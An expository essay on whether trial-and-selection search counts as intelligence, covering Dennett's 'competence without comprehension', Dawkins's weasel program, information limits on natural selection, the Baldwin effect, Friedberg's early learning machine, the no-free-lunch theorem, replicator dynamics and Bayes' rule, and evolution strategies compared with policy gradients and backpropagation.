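# Whether learning by trial and selection is a form of intelligence, and what evolution-like search implies for machine learning

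## The question, and the terms it needs

Trial and selection solves problems by producing variants, testing them, keeping the ones that do better and starting again from those. Other names for it include guess-and-check and generate-and-test. Natural selection works this way, as do the trial-and-error learning of animals, parts of many human crafts and a large family of computer algorithms. The procedure does not require anyone to know why a variant works, yet biologists credit it with the eye and the human brain, and engineers use versions of it to train and improve computer programs. These results have prompted a long argument over whether it is a form of intelligence and how capable it could make machines.

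### A complaint against Darwin

In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes an early critic of Charles Darwin, who wrote that if Darwin is right, then "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer" and a flawless machine can come into being without anyone knowing how to build one. The critic thought this absurd, but Dennett thinks it is an accurate summary of the theory, and true.

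Dennett attributes the complaint to Robert MacKenzie in 1868, but both the name and the date seem slightly off. Library catalogues list the book he cites, *The Darwinian Theory of the Transmutation of Species*, under Robert Mackenzie Beverley and date it to 1867. The Darwin Correspondence Project notes that Beverley wrote anonymously about Darwinian theory. Dennett's older essay *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995) credits the same words to an unsigned review in a periodical of February 1867, so some doubt remains about who first wrote them.

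The critic had a long tradition behind him. John Locke argued in 1690 that unthinking matter could no more produce a thinking being than nothing could produce matter, so a mind must have come first. Darwin's theory instead puts mind at the end of the process.

Dennett compares Darwin with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who described a general-purpose computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built one. At the time, a computer was a clerk who did long calculations. *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012) recounts how Turing broke this work into simpler steps. A clerk who has trouble telling a row of eleven nines from a row of ten, for example, can make a series of smaller comparisons instead, each too simple to need judgement. Repeating this process eventually leaves only steps that a machine can perform, and the machine can then do arithmetic perfectly without understanding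 what arithmetic is.

Darwin and Turing both accepted what the critic found absurd. Dennett calls their shared discovery "competence without comprehension." Competence means reliable success at a task, whatever produces it. Comprehension means understanding why something works, which a person shows by explaining it, predicting what a change would do and applying it to new cases. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to understand why this helps.

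Dennett's comparison of Darwin and Turing combines two different claims. Darwin's is that wings can arise without a designer who understands them. Turing's is that a machine can add without knowing what addition is, though its designer may know a great deal, and in 1936 the designer certainly did. Dennett raises this objection himself, and remarks that it seems to put Turing in the role of God. His reply draws on a 1950 paper in which Turing described machines that learn by changing some of their own rules, so that their later abilities need not all come from the programmer. The reply is fair, but it depends on the machine's ability to learn. To surpass what its designer knows, a machine needs some procedure for finding what the designer did not put in, and trial and selection is the oldest candidate.

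### Propose, test, keep, repeat

The procedure has four steps. A proposer, which can be anything that produces variants, generates candidates. A test scores or filters them. Some form of memory keeps the better ones, and the next round starts from those. In the simplest version, x is the current candidate, x′ is a variant of it and f is the test. If f(x′) is greater than f(x), x′ replaces x; otherwise x stays. In either case, the proposer then produces another variant. The rule uses only the scores, not the reasons for them. The score f(x) is the candidate's fitness, a word that in biology means expected reproductive success. The search space is the set of all candidates the proposer could ever produce.

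Evolution and animal learning both follow these steps. Caddis fly larvae harvest food from the water with a sieve, and larvae with slightly better sieves tended to leave more offspring, whose genes preserved the improvement. Dennett argues that there are real reasons why the design works, but that they are not represented in the larva's brain or in the process of selection. An animal learning a trick goes through the same steps within one lifetime. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan watched his terrier learn to open a garden gate by successive approximations, although anyone who saw only the finished act might have credited the dog with insight. The dog's varied movements were the proposals, and the opening of the gate was the test. Successful movements became more frequent, a regularity that Edward Thorndike called the law of effect.

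People also use trial and selection, with varying amounts of thought. Over the centuries, makers of lobster traps changed their designs, and changes that caught more lobsters were worth copying. Dennett allows that some features of the traps may have arisen by blind trial and error, but he has little doubt that the makers understood the reasons for most of them. A program that improves programs alters a piece of code, runs the altered copy, and keeps it if it gives the right answers in less time. These steps are the same whether the alterations are random or come from a language model, which is a program that generates text and code.

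In all four cases selection is cumulative, which means that each round starts from what earlier rounds kept. The cases differ in how much the proposer knows. Nobody thinks a caddis fly's mutations reflect an understanding of sieves, but a trap-maker who moves the entrance probably has some idea of how lobsters behave. So knowing that something arose through trial and selection isn't enough to tell us how much comprehension went into it.

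### Three questions that people run together

Writers often treat three questions as one: whether trial and selection can produce competence, whether it can produce an intelligent system with practical resources, and whether the procedure is itself intelligent. Much of the disagreement over evolution and artificial intelligence comes from using an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

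Biology provides strong evidence that trial and selection is competent at design. The argument would be circular if it called whatever evolved "well designed" and then praised evolution for designing well. Dennett avoids this by citing independent engineering measures. Scientists have tested the sharpness of an eagle's vision and an owl's hearing as they would test an instrument, and the organs do very well. This answers the Victorian critic, at least about eyes and ears. It does not show that the same procedure works with any proposer and any test, so anyone who wants to use it to write software needs evidence from software.

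The time and resources a search needs are a separate matter. Suppose a problem needs a million trials, one after another. They would take about twelve days at one second each, or twenty million years at one twenty-year generation each. Evolution eventually produced creatures with general capability, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including tasks they had never met before. But this took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and a laboratory has to work within a budget.

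Sceptics about evolution have long argued that there was not enough time. Dennett replies that they keep overlooking what he calls cranes, products of the basic process that then speed it up, such as sexual reproduction and human language and culture. More specifically, the mathematician Roger Penrose could not see how natural selection alone could evolve algorithms that judge whether other algorithms are valid, as people seem able to do. Dennett concedes that a single run of selection events would be unlikely to produce such algorithms even in billions of years, but answers that selection can repeat itself on many scales, with each level building on the last. His answer makes the outcome less mysterious, but it doesn't estimate the resources needed to repeat it, which are the main concern for anyone who hopes to build a machine this way.

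Whether the procedure is itself intelligent depends on what one means by intelligence, and the earlier answers do little to settle it. Dennett describes natural selection as a process ultimately without intelligence that has produced all the intelligence there is. He can therefore consistently hold that the procedure produces competence without being intelligent itself. Someone who counts any successful problem-solving as intelligence could instead call evolution intelligent and still think it a very bad way to build a machine. The answer depends largely on whether intelligence requires comprehension, and on whether comprehension is all-or-nothing or, as Dennett holds, comes in degrees.

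People keep making two mistakes about selection. Darwin's critic concluded that an ignorant process could not have made the products attributed to it, while others infer from brilliant products that the process must have some brilliance of its own. The journalist Tom Bethell complained in 1976, in a passage that Dennett reprints, that biologists called selection blind and blundering and then compared it to a composer or to Shakespeare. Dennett sides with the biologists, but Bethell did notice a real slide from admiring a result to supposing that something like a poet produced it, which the admiration alone does not justify.

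### Blind, random, search and learning

Biologists commonly call mutation random. The important sense here is that mutation is blind, meaning that, given what earlier rounds have kept, a variant's chance of appearing does not depend on whether it will succeed. The variation is still far from uniform, because some copying errors in DNA happen much more often than others.

A puzzle from Turing, quoted by the philosopher Jack Copeland, shows the difference between blind and random search. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The answer is 81, since 8 and 1 make 9 and 9 squared is 81. One method starts at 51 and works upwards, finding the answer on the thirty-first try. Another picks numbers at random until one fits, which takes 149 tries on average if there are 149 candidates and no record of past guesses. Both methods are blind because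 neither uses any information about where the answer lies, but only the second is random. A search that uses the fact that the answer must be a perfect square is no longer blind. It has only seven candidates to check, and 81 is the second.

Turing thought that random search probably works better than orderly search for learning. An orderly search can spend a very long time in a part of the search space that contains no solutions. Random sampling has the advantage when satisfactory solutions are plentiful, as he supposed they are for behaviour that would please a teacher.

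In the same passage Turing treats learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher or some other criterion. He had already gone further in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He listed evolution among them, as a search for combinations of genes with survival value as the criterion. Search and learning are still different things. Search means looking through candidates for one that does well, while learning means a lasting change in the learner that improves how it handles later cases. A program that tries thousands of moves in a sliding-block puzzle, solves it and stores nothing has searched but hasn't learned. A child can also learn the answer from a friend without any search. Dennett regards this as the great gift of language, because it lets individuals acquire abilities that others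 worked out without going through the tedious trial and error themselves. A search is also learning when the candidates are ways of behaving and the learner keeps the best one.

### Terms from machine learning

The controller of a simulated robot learning to walk is a mathematical function that turns joint positions into motor commands. A rule like this, from situations to actions, is called a policy. The function's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and training means changing them until the robot walks well. The reward is a number that scores behaviour, which here could be the distance the robot covers before it falls. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by reward more likely.

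An evolutionary algorithm would train this robot by keeping a population of controllers, altering or recombining them, and discarding those with which the robot falls over soonest. It needs only the scores from the test. Evolution strategies are a related method that keeps a single central set of parameters. The program creates many randomly perturbed versions of this set, scores each one, and moves the central set towards those that scored best.

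Gradient descent, the standard way to train large models, uses more information. It starts from a loss, a measure of error that changes smoothly as the parameters change. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter at once, and each update takes a small step downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the loss

Gradient descent and guess-and-check are more alike mathematically than they seem, although gradient descent can calculate which direction lowers the loss without trying any variants.

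A language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and writes by choosing one piece after another. In pretraining, the long first stage, gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts an enormous body of existing text more accurately. Most of that text was written by people who had already tried and discarded a great deal. Unlike random mutations, a language model's proposals are therefore far from blind on any subject that its training text covers well.

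Developers often let such a model attempt a problem many times and have a program check the answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model is right once in a hundred attempts, pass@1 is 1 per cent. If the attempts are independent, pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though no attempt uses the ones before it.

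## Why keeping partial successes works when guessing fails

### The weasel phrase

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how much difference cumulative selection makes. The program has to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Using 26 capital letters and a space, there are 27²⁸ possible strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10³⁰ years to produce the line by typing whole strings at random.

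Dawkins's program starts from one random string. It makes many copies, with a small chance of error in each character, and keeps the copy closest to the target phrase as the starting point for the next round. In the run he printed, 3 of the 28 characters are right at the start, 11 in the tenth generation, 20 in the twentieth and 24 in the thirtieth. The whole phrase appears in generation 43. The first version took about half an hour, and a version in a faster programming language took 11 seconds.

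The program is fast because each correct letter improves the score on its own. With an all-or-nothing test, a string with 27 of its 28 letters correct would score no better than a random one. Someone who could test each position separately would need at most 27 guesses per position, or 756 in all. The program can't do this, but it can keep most of the correct letters it has found while it looks for the others.

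Dawkins warned that the example is misleading because his program scores every copy by its resemblance to a distant target. Evolution has no target, and organisms survive or reproduce according to how well they do now. The programmer also has to know the phrase beforehand, so the program can't discover anything new to him. It shows that improvements accumulate quickly if partial successes score better than none, but it doesn't show that half-finished organs meet this condition. Dawkins later preferred other people's programs that evolved simulated spider webs and scored them by the flies they caught, because nobody had to specify the best web in advance.

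### The same search with two different scores

A simpler problem allows an exact comparison. The candidate is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of bits that match a hidden string. In each round, the program copies the candidate, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the candidate with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

If k bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least k/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most e·n/k rounds. Adding up these waits, from n wrong bits down to one, gives

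e·n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ e·n·ln n

For 100 bits, this comes to roughly 1,250 evaluations. Each improvement takes longer as fewer wrong bits remain, from about five rounds when 50 bits are wrong to about 270 when only one is.

Suppose instead that a string scores 1 if all 100 bits are right and 0 otherwise. The program proposes and keeps copies by the same rules as before, but every wrong string now has the same score, so nothing guides its search. It needs around 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could solve the all-or-nothing problem only for strings about ten bits longer, whereas with the graded score it could handle strings several hundred times as long.

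That shape depends on the proposer as well as the test. Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he wrote in 1960, that a way of comparing candidates is by itself no better than exhaustive search. The searcher also needs a way to propose new candidates that resemble the successful ones. If Dawkins's program had typed a completely new string each time, counting the correct letters would have been useless. Gradual improvement, or hill-climbing, is possible because small changes to a candidate tend to produce small changes in its score. Minsky noted that where this holds, the effort of finding the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of things one can adjust.

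### How much information a test can provide

Even a well-shaped score can supply only a limited amount of information per selection. A test that picks the best of m candidates has m possible results, so it supplies at most log₂ m bits, where one bit is enough to halve the possibilities. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates supplies at most about 10 bits, and choosing the best of a million only about 20. Specifying the weasel phrase takes about 133 bits. A program that keeps the best of 100 copies gains at most 6.6 bits per generation, so it needs about 20 generations even if it gains the maximum every time.

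By the same calculation, an all-or-nothing test provides little information when almost every candidate fails, because another failure is expected. Minsky quotes Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, who had a similar worry about learning chess from results alone. A win, loss or draw provides at most 1.6 bits of information about all the decisions in a game, and Newell doubted that this was enough to learn from in the time available. He wanted programs to break the game into smaller goals and learn from success at each one.

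In biology, the limit depends on how many offspring selection can remove. The online essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children. If the population is to stay the same size, only two of the children can reproduce, and narrowing 16 to two provides 3 bits of information. This is a maximum because some animals die by accident, regardless of their genes.

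The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that evolution accumulates about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, that comes to over 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay found that the rate can be much higher in species that reproduce sexually. A population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits, if parents also recombine their genes.

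The square root arises because recombination keeps spreading a population out. If there are a million genes, each with an even chance of being the good version, shuffling them gives some offspring more good genes than others, and the better half of the population has about 400 more than the average. Selection can keep that half, and mating then shuffles the genes again. The same arithmetic applies to harmful mutations. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, if individuals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, removing the worse half of the population reduces that average by around √N.

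MacKay's estimate assumes that each good gene adds to fitness separately, much as each correct letter added to the score in Dawkins's program. Real genes often help only in combination, and recombination can break up combinations that selection has just favoured. So √G is best read as an estimate of what recombination can achieve when genes act separately, and a species whose useful genes depend heavily on one another should gain less.

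The limits also depend on what one counts as a cost. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measured information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes. Fixing n positions in a DNA sequence, for example, amounts to 2n bits, since each position has four possible letters. They proved that the gain in one generation cannot exceed

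k × N × C

where N is the population size and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. If half of an asexual population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1, and the ceiling is N bits.

Hledík and colleagues explain that this ceiling is far above Kimura's figure because earlier calculations treated the spread of a good gene as certain, as if selection were extremely strong. In that case, each unit of C yields only one bit for the whole population. Weak selection can yield up to N bits per unit, because less of it goes into speeding up a gene's spread and more into changing whether the gene eventually takes over the population. In one of their simulations, a population of 40 maintained 88 bits spread over 1,000 genes, although each good gene gave an advantage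 of only 1 per cent. Evolutionary algorithms benefit less from this, since every member of a large population needs its own evaluation.

### How learning can turn a peak into a slope

It is much harder to say whether evolution can find a combination of genes that is useless until complete. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) studies an extreme case, an imagined organism with a small neural network (a set of simple units joined by connections) that is useful only if all 20 of its possible connections have the right setting. Only one combination in 2²⁰, or about a million, works, and the others are all equally bad.

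Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 makes the connection, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? provides a switch that the organism can set during its lifetime. The good network has every connection, so a 0 is always a mistake. The simulation began with 1,000 organisms. On average, half their genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0. Each organism had up to 1,000 learning trials. Learning was just setting all the switches at random in each trial and stopping if the good network appeared.

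The organisms then bred. An organism born with the complete network was 20 times as likely to be a parent as one that never found it. The odds for an organism that learned the network were in between, and were higher the earlier it learned.

Learning lets selection favour organisms whose genes are closer to the full solution. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open switches has 1,024 combinations to try, and a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one in 1,000 trials. An organism with fifteen correct genes and five open switches has only 32 combinations to try, so it usually succeeds within a few dozen trials. Each additional correct gene halves the average time needed, and organisms that succeed sooner leave more offspring. Without learning, both organisms would have failed, so selection could not have favoured the second.

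*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) summarises the simulation and reports that the 0 form disappeared within about 20 generations. That is about 20,000 organisms, compared with around a million for a search by chance. By then about 55 per cent of the genes were 1 and the rest were still ?, and these proportions changed little afterwards. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to fix the last few genes, because organisms can learn those settings so quickly. Without learning, the same evolutionary search never solved the problem.

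Learning reduces the number of organisms the search needs, though not the number of guesses. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each make up to a million guesses in the first generation, which is about the size of the search space. But trying a new switch setting takes far less time and energy than growing a new animal. Learning also helps a population keep a good combination once it appears. An organism that has the combination will usually mate with one that doesn't, and their offspring will inherit only part of it, but offspring that can learn may still work out the rest.

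In this process, nothing an organism learns passes directly into its genes. Biologists call this indirect influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan add that direct inheritance would be hard to arrange even in principle, because something would have to work out which genetic changes would produce the learned behaviour.

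However, their organism must already be able to recognise the good network when it finds it, so the simulation assumes an internal test that evolution would somehow have had to supply first. A later paper, *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, points out that the organisms search at random and don't learn in the usual sense. This objection is weaker, since a better way of learning should only make the slope easier to climb. The more serious uncertainty is whether evolution in real biology already has plenty of gentle slopes. If it does, Hinton and Nowlan accept that the Baldwin effect is of little interest.

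Cooperation can have a similar effect, as Houghton showed by changing the simulation. His 1,024 organisms had no ? genes and met in groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The starting population contained about one successful group on average, yet the average number of correct genes per organism rose rapidly to 16, then slowly towards 20. When each member had 16 correct genes, a group already had a 97 per cent chance of success, so further improvement could add little. Houghton calls the model simple to the point of caricature, and he doubts that either cooperation or learning could help evolve an organ, such as an eye, that is useless when only 5 per cent complete.

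### A machine that did worse than guessing

An early attempt to improve computer programs by trial and selection shows that giving partial credit can work very badly. In 1958 Friedberg described a machine that tried many programs and recorded which instructions most often went with success. Each program had 64 instructions, each in a fixed location, and ran on a very simple simulated computer. When a program succeeded, its instructions became more likely to appear in the same locations again. The tasks were tiny, such as taking two bits and producing a 1 only if both were 1.

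The machine kept something from its successes and learned to solve a few of these tasks, but Minsky reports that it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

Minsky blamed this partly on the "mesa phenomenon", named after the flat-topped hills. Changing one instruction in a program usually has either no effect on its performance or a very large one. A search that moves in small steps can therefore spend a long time on flat ground without learning anything. Random guessing at least tries something substantially different each time. Minsky thought that for really difficult problems, the usual trouble with hill-climbing was finding any significant peak at all, though many people thought the main danger was getting stuck on a low one.

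Minsky also thought that Friedberg's machine gave credit to the wrong things. When a program succeeded, the machine rewarded each instruction separately, including any that had done nothing. Rewarding each part separately works for the weasel phrase because a correct letter is correct whatever the other letters are. But an instruction that copies a number is useful only if other instructions put the right number there and later use the copy. Minsky argued that the credit in a program belongs to groups of instructions that carry out a function together. AI researchers still use the name "credit-assignment problem" for the difficulty of deciding which parts of a long performance deserve the credit.

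Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried several improvements and compared their machines with others that lacked the scoring mechanism. By Minsky's account, the results were now only a little worse than chance. Friedberg's team still took the comparison as evidence that scoring could provide a basis for learning. Minsky disagreed. He thought the changes had mostly made the search take larger steps, which brought it closer to random guessing, and he wanted to see it beat chance before he accepted their conclusion.

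The team had some success when they broke a problem into parts and solved the parts in order, although this did not use the reward mechanism. This led Minsky to think that a learning system would need a series of gradually harder problems, each of which it could solve by combining methods from earlier ones. Otherwise, it would have to start with advanced abilities or rely on "fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution." He suspected that even evolution needed early mechanisms for keeping useful groups of genes together.

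Friedberg's result shows that his way of changing programs and rewarding instructions was poorly suited to how programs work. It doesn't show that trial and selection can't write programs. A different way of proposing changes, or a test that gave credit for useful intermediate results, might have done much better.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

A famous theorem appears to extend this pessimism to every search method. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores. A problem, in their sense, is any way of assigning a score to each candidate. They compared algorithms by the scores they find after testing m different candidates, and proved that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

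Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, and P is the probability of seeing a particular series of scores d. If every problem counts equally, all algorithms therefore have the same average performance. Hill-climbing does no better than random search, or even than deliberately going downhill.

A small example makes this less surprising. Suppose there are three candidates and each scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible problems. If the first candidate scores 1, four problems remain. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so the first result gives no reason to try one before the other. The same is true at every stage for any number of candidates.

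Search can still succeed on real problems despite the theorem. The theorem averages over every possible assignment of scores, and almost all of these are effectively random, so similar candidates have unrelated scores. For strings of 100 bits, such an assignment has 2¹⁰⁰ entries and no pattern that a search could use. Problems in the physical world are rarely like this. A wing slightly longer than a good wing will usually fly about as well, so testing one wing provides information about others.

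Wolpert and Macready say that the problems people face certainly do not follow the uniform distribution. They say an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it has to solve. Years of research on the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced algorithms that suit the kinds of route researchers care about. The theorem also measures search effort only by the number of different candidates tested, so it does not show that two algorithms take equally long to run.

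The no-free-lunch theorem does rule out a method that is better than its rivals on every kind of problem. Wolpert and Macready add that knowing a problem has some structure isn't enough to justify a particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to suit that structure. Friedberg's computer, for example, had a perfectly regular structure, but his machine's small changes didn't exploit it. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the theorem, Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest that many papers would never appear if researchers had to explain how they had got round it. An honest explanation would usually be that the method assumes something about its problems that is often true.

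Nobody chose the methods of natural selection to suit its problems. They fit well partly because many small changes in the physical world have small effects. But Hinton and Nowlan point out that evolution's success doesn't show that its search space would have useful slopes if organisms couldn't adapt during their lives. Some of those slopes may exist because earlier evolution produced animals that could learn, which would make learning a good example of what Dennett calls a crane.

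## The mathematics that selection shares with learning

### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose a population contains three types of organism, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their fitnesses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If there are no mutations, the next generation follows what biologists call the replicator equation:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Multiplying each share by its fitness gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to a mean fitness of 0.43. Dividing by 0.43 gives new shares of about 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42. The type that was rarest is now the most common, and after five generations it makes up 93 per cent of the population.

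Now suppose a doctor gives three possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A test comes back positive, which would happen with probability 0.2 under the first diagnosis, 0.5 under the second and 0.9 under the third. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence, the doctor multiplies each old probability by the probability of the result under that diagnosis (its likelihood), then divides each product by the sum of the three. The new probabilities are again 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out this match.

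Fitness can be greater than 1, because an organism can leave two or more offspring, while a likelihood can't, but this difference doesn't affect the shares. In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt and colleagues (2025) treat fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends only on the environment, and this factor cancels when fitness is divided by its mean. Fitnesses of 2, 5 and 9 would have given the same shares.

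Iacovacci (2026) argues in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the replicator equation describes any proportional growth, and many things that grow proportionally aren't inferring anything. If someone has three savings accounts with different interest rates, each account's share of the total follows the same equation. A population that follows it therefore isn't necessarily learning about its environment as the doctor learns about the patient. The equation also covers cases that Bayes' rule does not, because a trait's fitness can depend on how common the trait is, while a likelihood doesn't depend on how probable the hypothesis already is. For example, a rare colour pattern may protect an insect because few predators have learned to look for it. Harper and Shalizi both describe Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation.

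The equation also never creates a new hypothesis, which is a bigger gap. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, however fit it would be. Mutation requires a second step that moves a fraction of each type's offspring to other types. If 1 per cent of the third type's offspring mutate into a fourth type, the fourth starts with a share of about 0.004, and selection can then increase it.

*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) connects selection and mutation to a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for tracking something that changes between observations, such as a ship that appears on radar only now and then. Mutation corresponds to the ship's movement. But the tracking method needs a list of every place the ship could be, and the biological equation likewise needs a list of every possible type at the start. The match also assumes an infinite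 population. In a finite population, a beneficial new mutant can easily die out by chance.

Iacovacci prefers to see each mutation as a natural experiment, in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring receives the treatment. He shows that the change in mean fitness has two parts:

change in mean fitness = variance of fitness ÷ mean fitness + effect of mutations

In the example above, the variance is 0.072, so selection alone raises the mean by 0.17, from 0.43 to 0.60. The second part is the average effect of mutations across all parents, weighted by fitness, and it is negative when most mutations are harmful. His proof covers asexual organisms in an unchanging environment. His own objection to the Bayesian reading seems to apply here too, since parents leave different numbers of offspring but nothing draws a conclusion from the difference.

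### Finding a slope from scores alone

The mathematics of evolution strategies is closer to gradient descent. Suppose a program has one adjustable parameter θ and F(θ) is its score. The method makes copies with the parameter changed to θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the change and ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For small changes,

F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σε × slope

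Multiplying both sides by ε/σ gives

F(θ + σε) × ε/σ ≈ F(θ) × ε/σ + ε² × slope

Averaged over many copies, the first term on the right disappears because ε is positive as often as negative. The average of ε² is 1, so only the slope is left. With n copies, the estimate is therefore

(1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The program multiplies this estimate by a step size and adds the result to θ. With many parameters, each εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, and the same formula estimates all the slopes at once.

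For example, take the score F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3, and start at θ = 1 with σ = 0.1. A copy with ε = 1 scores −3.61, and a copy with ε = −1 scores −4.41. The formula gives (−3.61 + 4.41) ÷ 0.2 = 4, the exact slope at θ = 1. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used mirrored pairs like this to reduce the noise in its estimates.

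The program keeps neither copy, and the bad one is as useful as the good one because it shows which direction to avoid. This differs from natural selection, where a failed organism contributes to the next generation only by leaving more room for the others.

For larger changes, the formula gives the slope of the average score around θ, a blurred version of F. The method can therefore work when the score has sudden jumps, but it makes no progress if all the copies score the same. Salimans and colleagues had this problem when they trained neural networks to play Atari video games. Some altered networks always chose the same action, whatever was on the screen. The researchers had to change how the networks processed the image before random changes varied their behaviour enough to earn occasional rewards.

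### Making rewarded actions more likely

Most reinforcement learning varies the actions instead of the parameters. In the policy-gradient method, the policy gives each possible action a probability and chooses among them by chance. After an attempt that earns a total reward R, the program moves the parameters in the direction

R × Σ (slope of log p(aₜ))

where p(aₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at time t. This raises the probability of those actions in proportion to the reward, much as Thorndike's law of effect describes for animals. The logarithm corrects for how often the policy tries each action. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so a rare action gets a larger adjustment when it succeeds, which makes up for its having fewer chances.

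Suppose a policy turns left with probability p = 0.25, and only left turns earn a reward of 1. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, or 0.75. Each left turn therefore produces an adjustment of 0.75, and right turns produce none because they earn no reward. The policy turns left a quarter of the time, so the average adjustment is 0.1875, which equals p(1 − p), the true slope of the expected reward.

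The formula for evolution strategies has the same structure. Here the program tries a set of parameters, and for bell-curve noise the slope of the log-probability of trying that set is ε/σ. Replacing the sum over actions with ε/σ gives the earlier formula.

Policy gradients and evolution strategies are noisy for different reasons. A robot may take a thousand actions before it falls over, and the policy-gradient rule gives all of them credit for the distance it covered, including the stumble at the end. Salimans and colleagues show that this noise grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. Engineers can reduce it by counting only rewards that follow soon after an action, but this gives the wrong answer when actions have lasting effects. Evolution strategies change the parameters only once per attempt, so their noise doesn't depend on the number of actions.

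The error in the estimated slope grows with the number of parameters, because each attempt produces only one score, which the program has to use to estimate the effect of every parameter. If the score changes at a constant rate in each direction and the estimate uses differences from the current score, the average squared error is (d + 1)/n times the squared size of the true slope, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of copies. With a million parameters, it takes about a million copies to bring the noise down to the size of the slope. A program can use fewer copies and still move uphill on average, but only if it takes smaller steps, and therefore more of them.

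### What backpropagation adds

Backpropagation avoids this extra computation when the whole calculation is known and smooth. It works backwards from the output and calculates how much each parameter affected it. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the input is 2, w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 4, the output is 24. Increasing w₁ slightly raises the output by 8 times the increase, because the change is multiplied by 2 and then by 4. The slope for w₁ is therefore 8, and the slope for w₂ is 6, because w₂ multiplies 2 × 3. Even in a large network, one backward pass gives the slopes for all the parameters, because it reuses the results for later steps when calculating those for earlier ones.

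Salimans and colleagues report that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per attempt. Backpropagation therefore makes each attempt take about three times as much computation, more or less regardless of the number of parameters. Changing the parameters one at a time would instead take a billion extra attempts for a network with a billion parameters. Backpropagation also needs more memory, since it has to store the intermediate results.

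Backpropagation solves one part of the credit-assignment problem that Minsky saw in Friedberg's machine, because it calculates the effect of each parameter given the current values of all the others. It can't calculate how a video game or a physical room will respond to an action, so the policy-gradient method uses trial and error for that part. Backpropagation then calculates how each parameter affected the probabilities of the actions, but it can't determine which of those actions contributed to the reward.

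The disadvantage of evolution strategies in large networks may also be smaller than one would expect from the number of parameters. Giving a simple model a second copy of every input doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, because the difficulty depends on how many independent directions affect the score. Salimans and colleagues got slightly better results with larger networks, and other researchers have since applied the method to large language models.

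"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" reports that evolution strategies did better than a leading reinforcement-learning method on 23 Atari games and worse on 28, using about as much computation but roughly three times as much game play. On simulated robots, evolution strategies needed nearly eight times as much experience as another policy-gradient method to learn one walking task, but less than a third as much to learn to swim.

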